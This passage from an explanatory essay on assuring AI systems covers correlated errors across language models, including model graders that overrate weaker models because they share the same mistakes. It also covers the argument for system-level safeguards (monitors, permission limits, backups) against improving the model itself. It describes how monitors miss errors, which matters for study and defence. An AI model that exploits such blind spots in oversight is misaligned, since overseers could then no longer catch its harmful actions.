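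It isn't clear whether models' errors will overlap less as models improve. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) analysed multiple-choice answers from hundreds of models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one leaderboard of 71 models, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies. When one model graded others, it overrated those weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it shared the mistake.

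Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite trend in code, where stronger models failed in more distinctive ways. The results don't necessarily conflict, because the code study measured whether programs failed the same tests, while the other study measured whether wrong answers matched. Developers therefore need to measure how much failures overlap for their own task and pair of models.

### Assuring the system or the model

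Bloomfield and Rushby argue that as more of a system consists of AI, developers focus more on making the model itself safe, when they should be designing a system that uses it safely. Nobody knows exactly how a language model works, and further training can't remove all its harmful outputs because it has huge numbers of individually rare defects. If the system has a specific purpose, however, engineers can identify the possible harms and work out how much assurance each one needs. They can then add external checks, separate the components and provide fail-safe mechanisms. For the database agent, this means starting from the harm a wrong deletion would do to the company rather than the model's benchmark score.

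Theirs is a two-page position paper with no new data. They also dismiss superintelligent AI as a remote concern, but the engineering argument doesn't depend on that. A more serious difficulty is that they expect many of the external checks to need AI as well. They call for research on checkers, some of them AI-based, that differ from the systems they check and can be shown to be more reliable, but building an AI-based one means improving a model.

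There is a good case for improving the model itself. Suppose an agent makes a dangerous proposal once in 1,000 tasks and its monitors have 90% coverage, so that one task in 10,000 ends in harm. Making dangerous proposals ten times rarer would reduce the harm as much as raising coverage to 99%. A safer model also benefits every other application that uses it, including those without a monitor. Measurements of shared errors support this approach too. In the study by Gorbett and colleagues, greater accuracy reduced shared errors more than changing the model family did. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* concludes that reliability has to come from better models or from grounding their answers, not from consensus.

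But a better model may not deliver the full tenfold gain, because its monitor may also miss the errors that remain. It is also impractical to show by testing that dangerous proposals are rarer than about one in 10,000. A permission limit doesn't depend on either figure, and it still applies when the company replaces the model.

Bloomfield and Rushby accept that improving models is "welcome and necessary", so the disagreement is mainly about which part of the system the safety claim should rest on. For the database agent, most of the claim can rest on a permission limit and a tested backup. A model that gives medical advice in conversation has no equivalent limit, so much more of the claim has to rest on the model itself.
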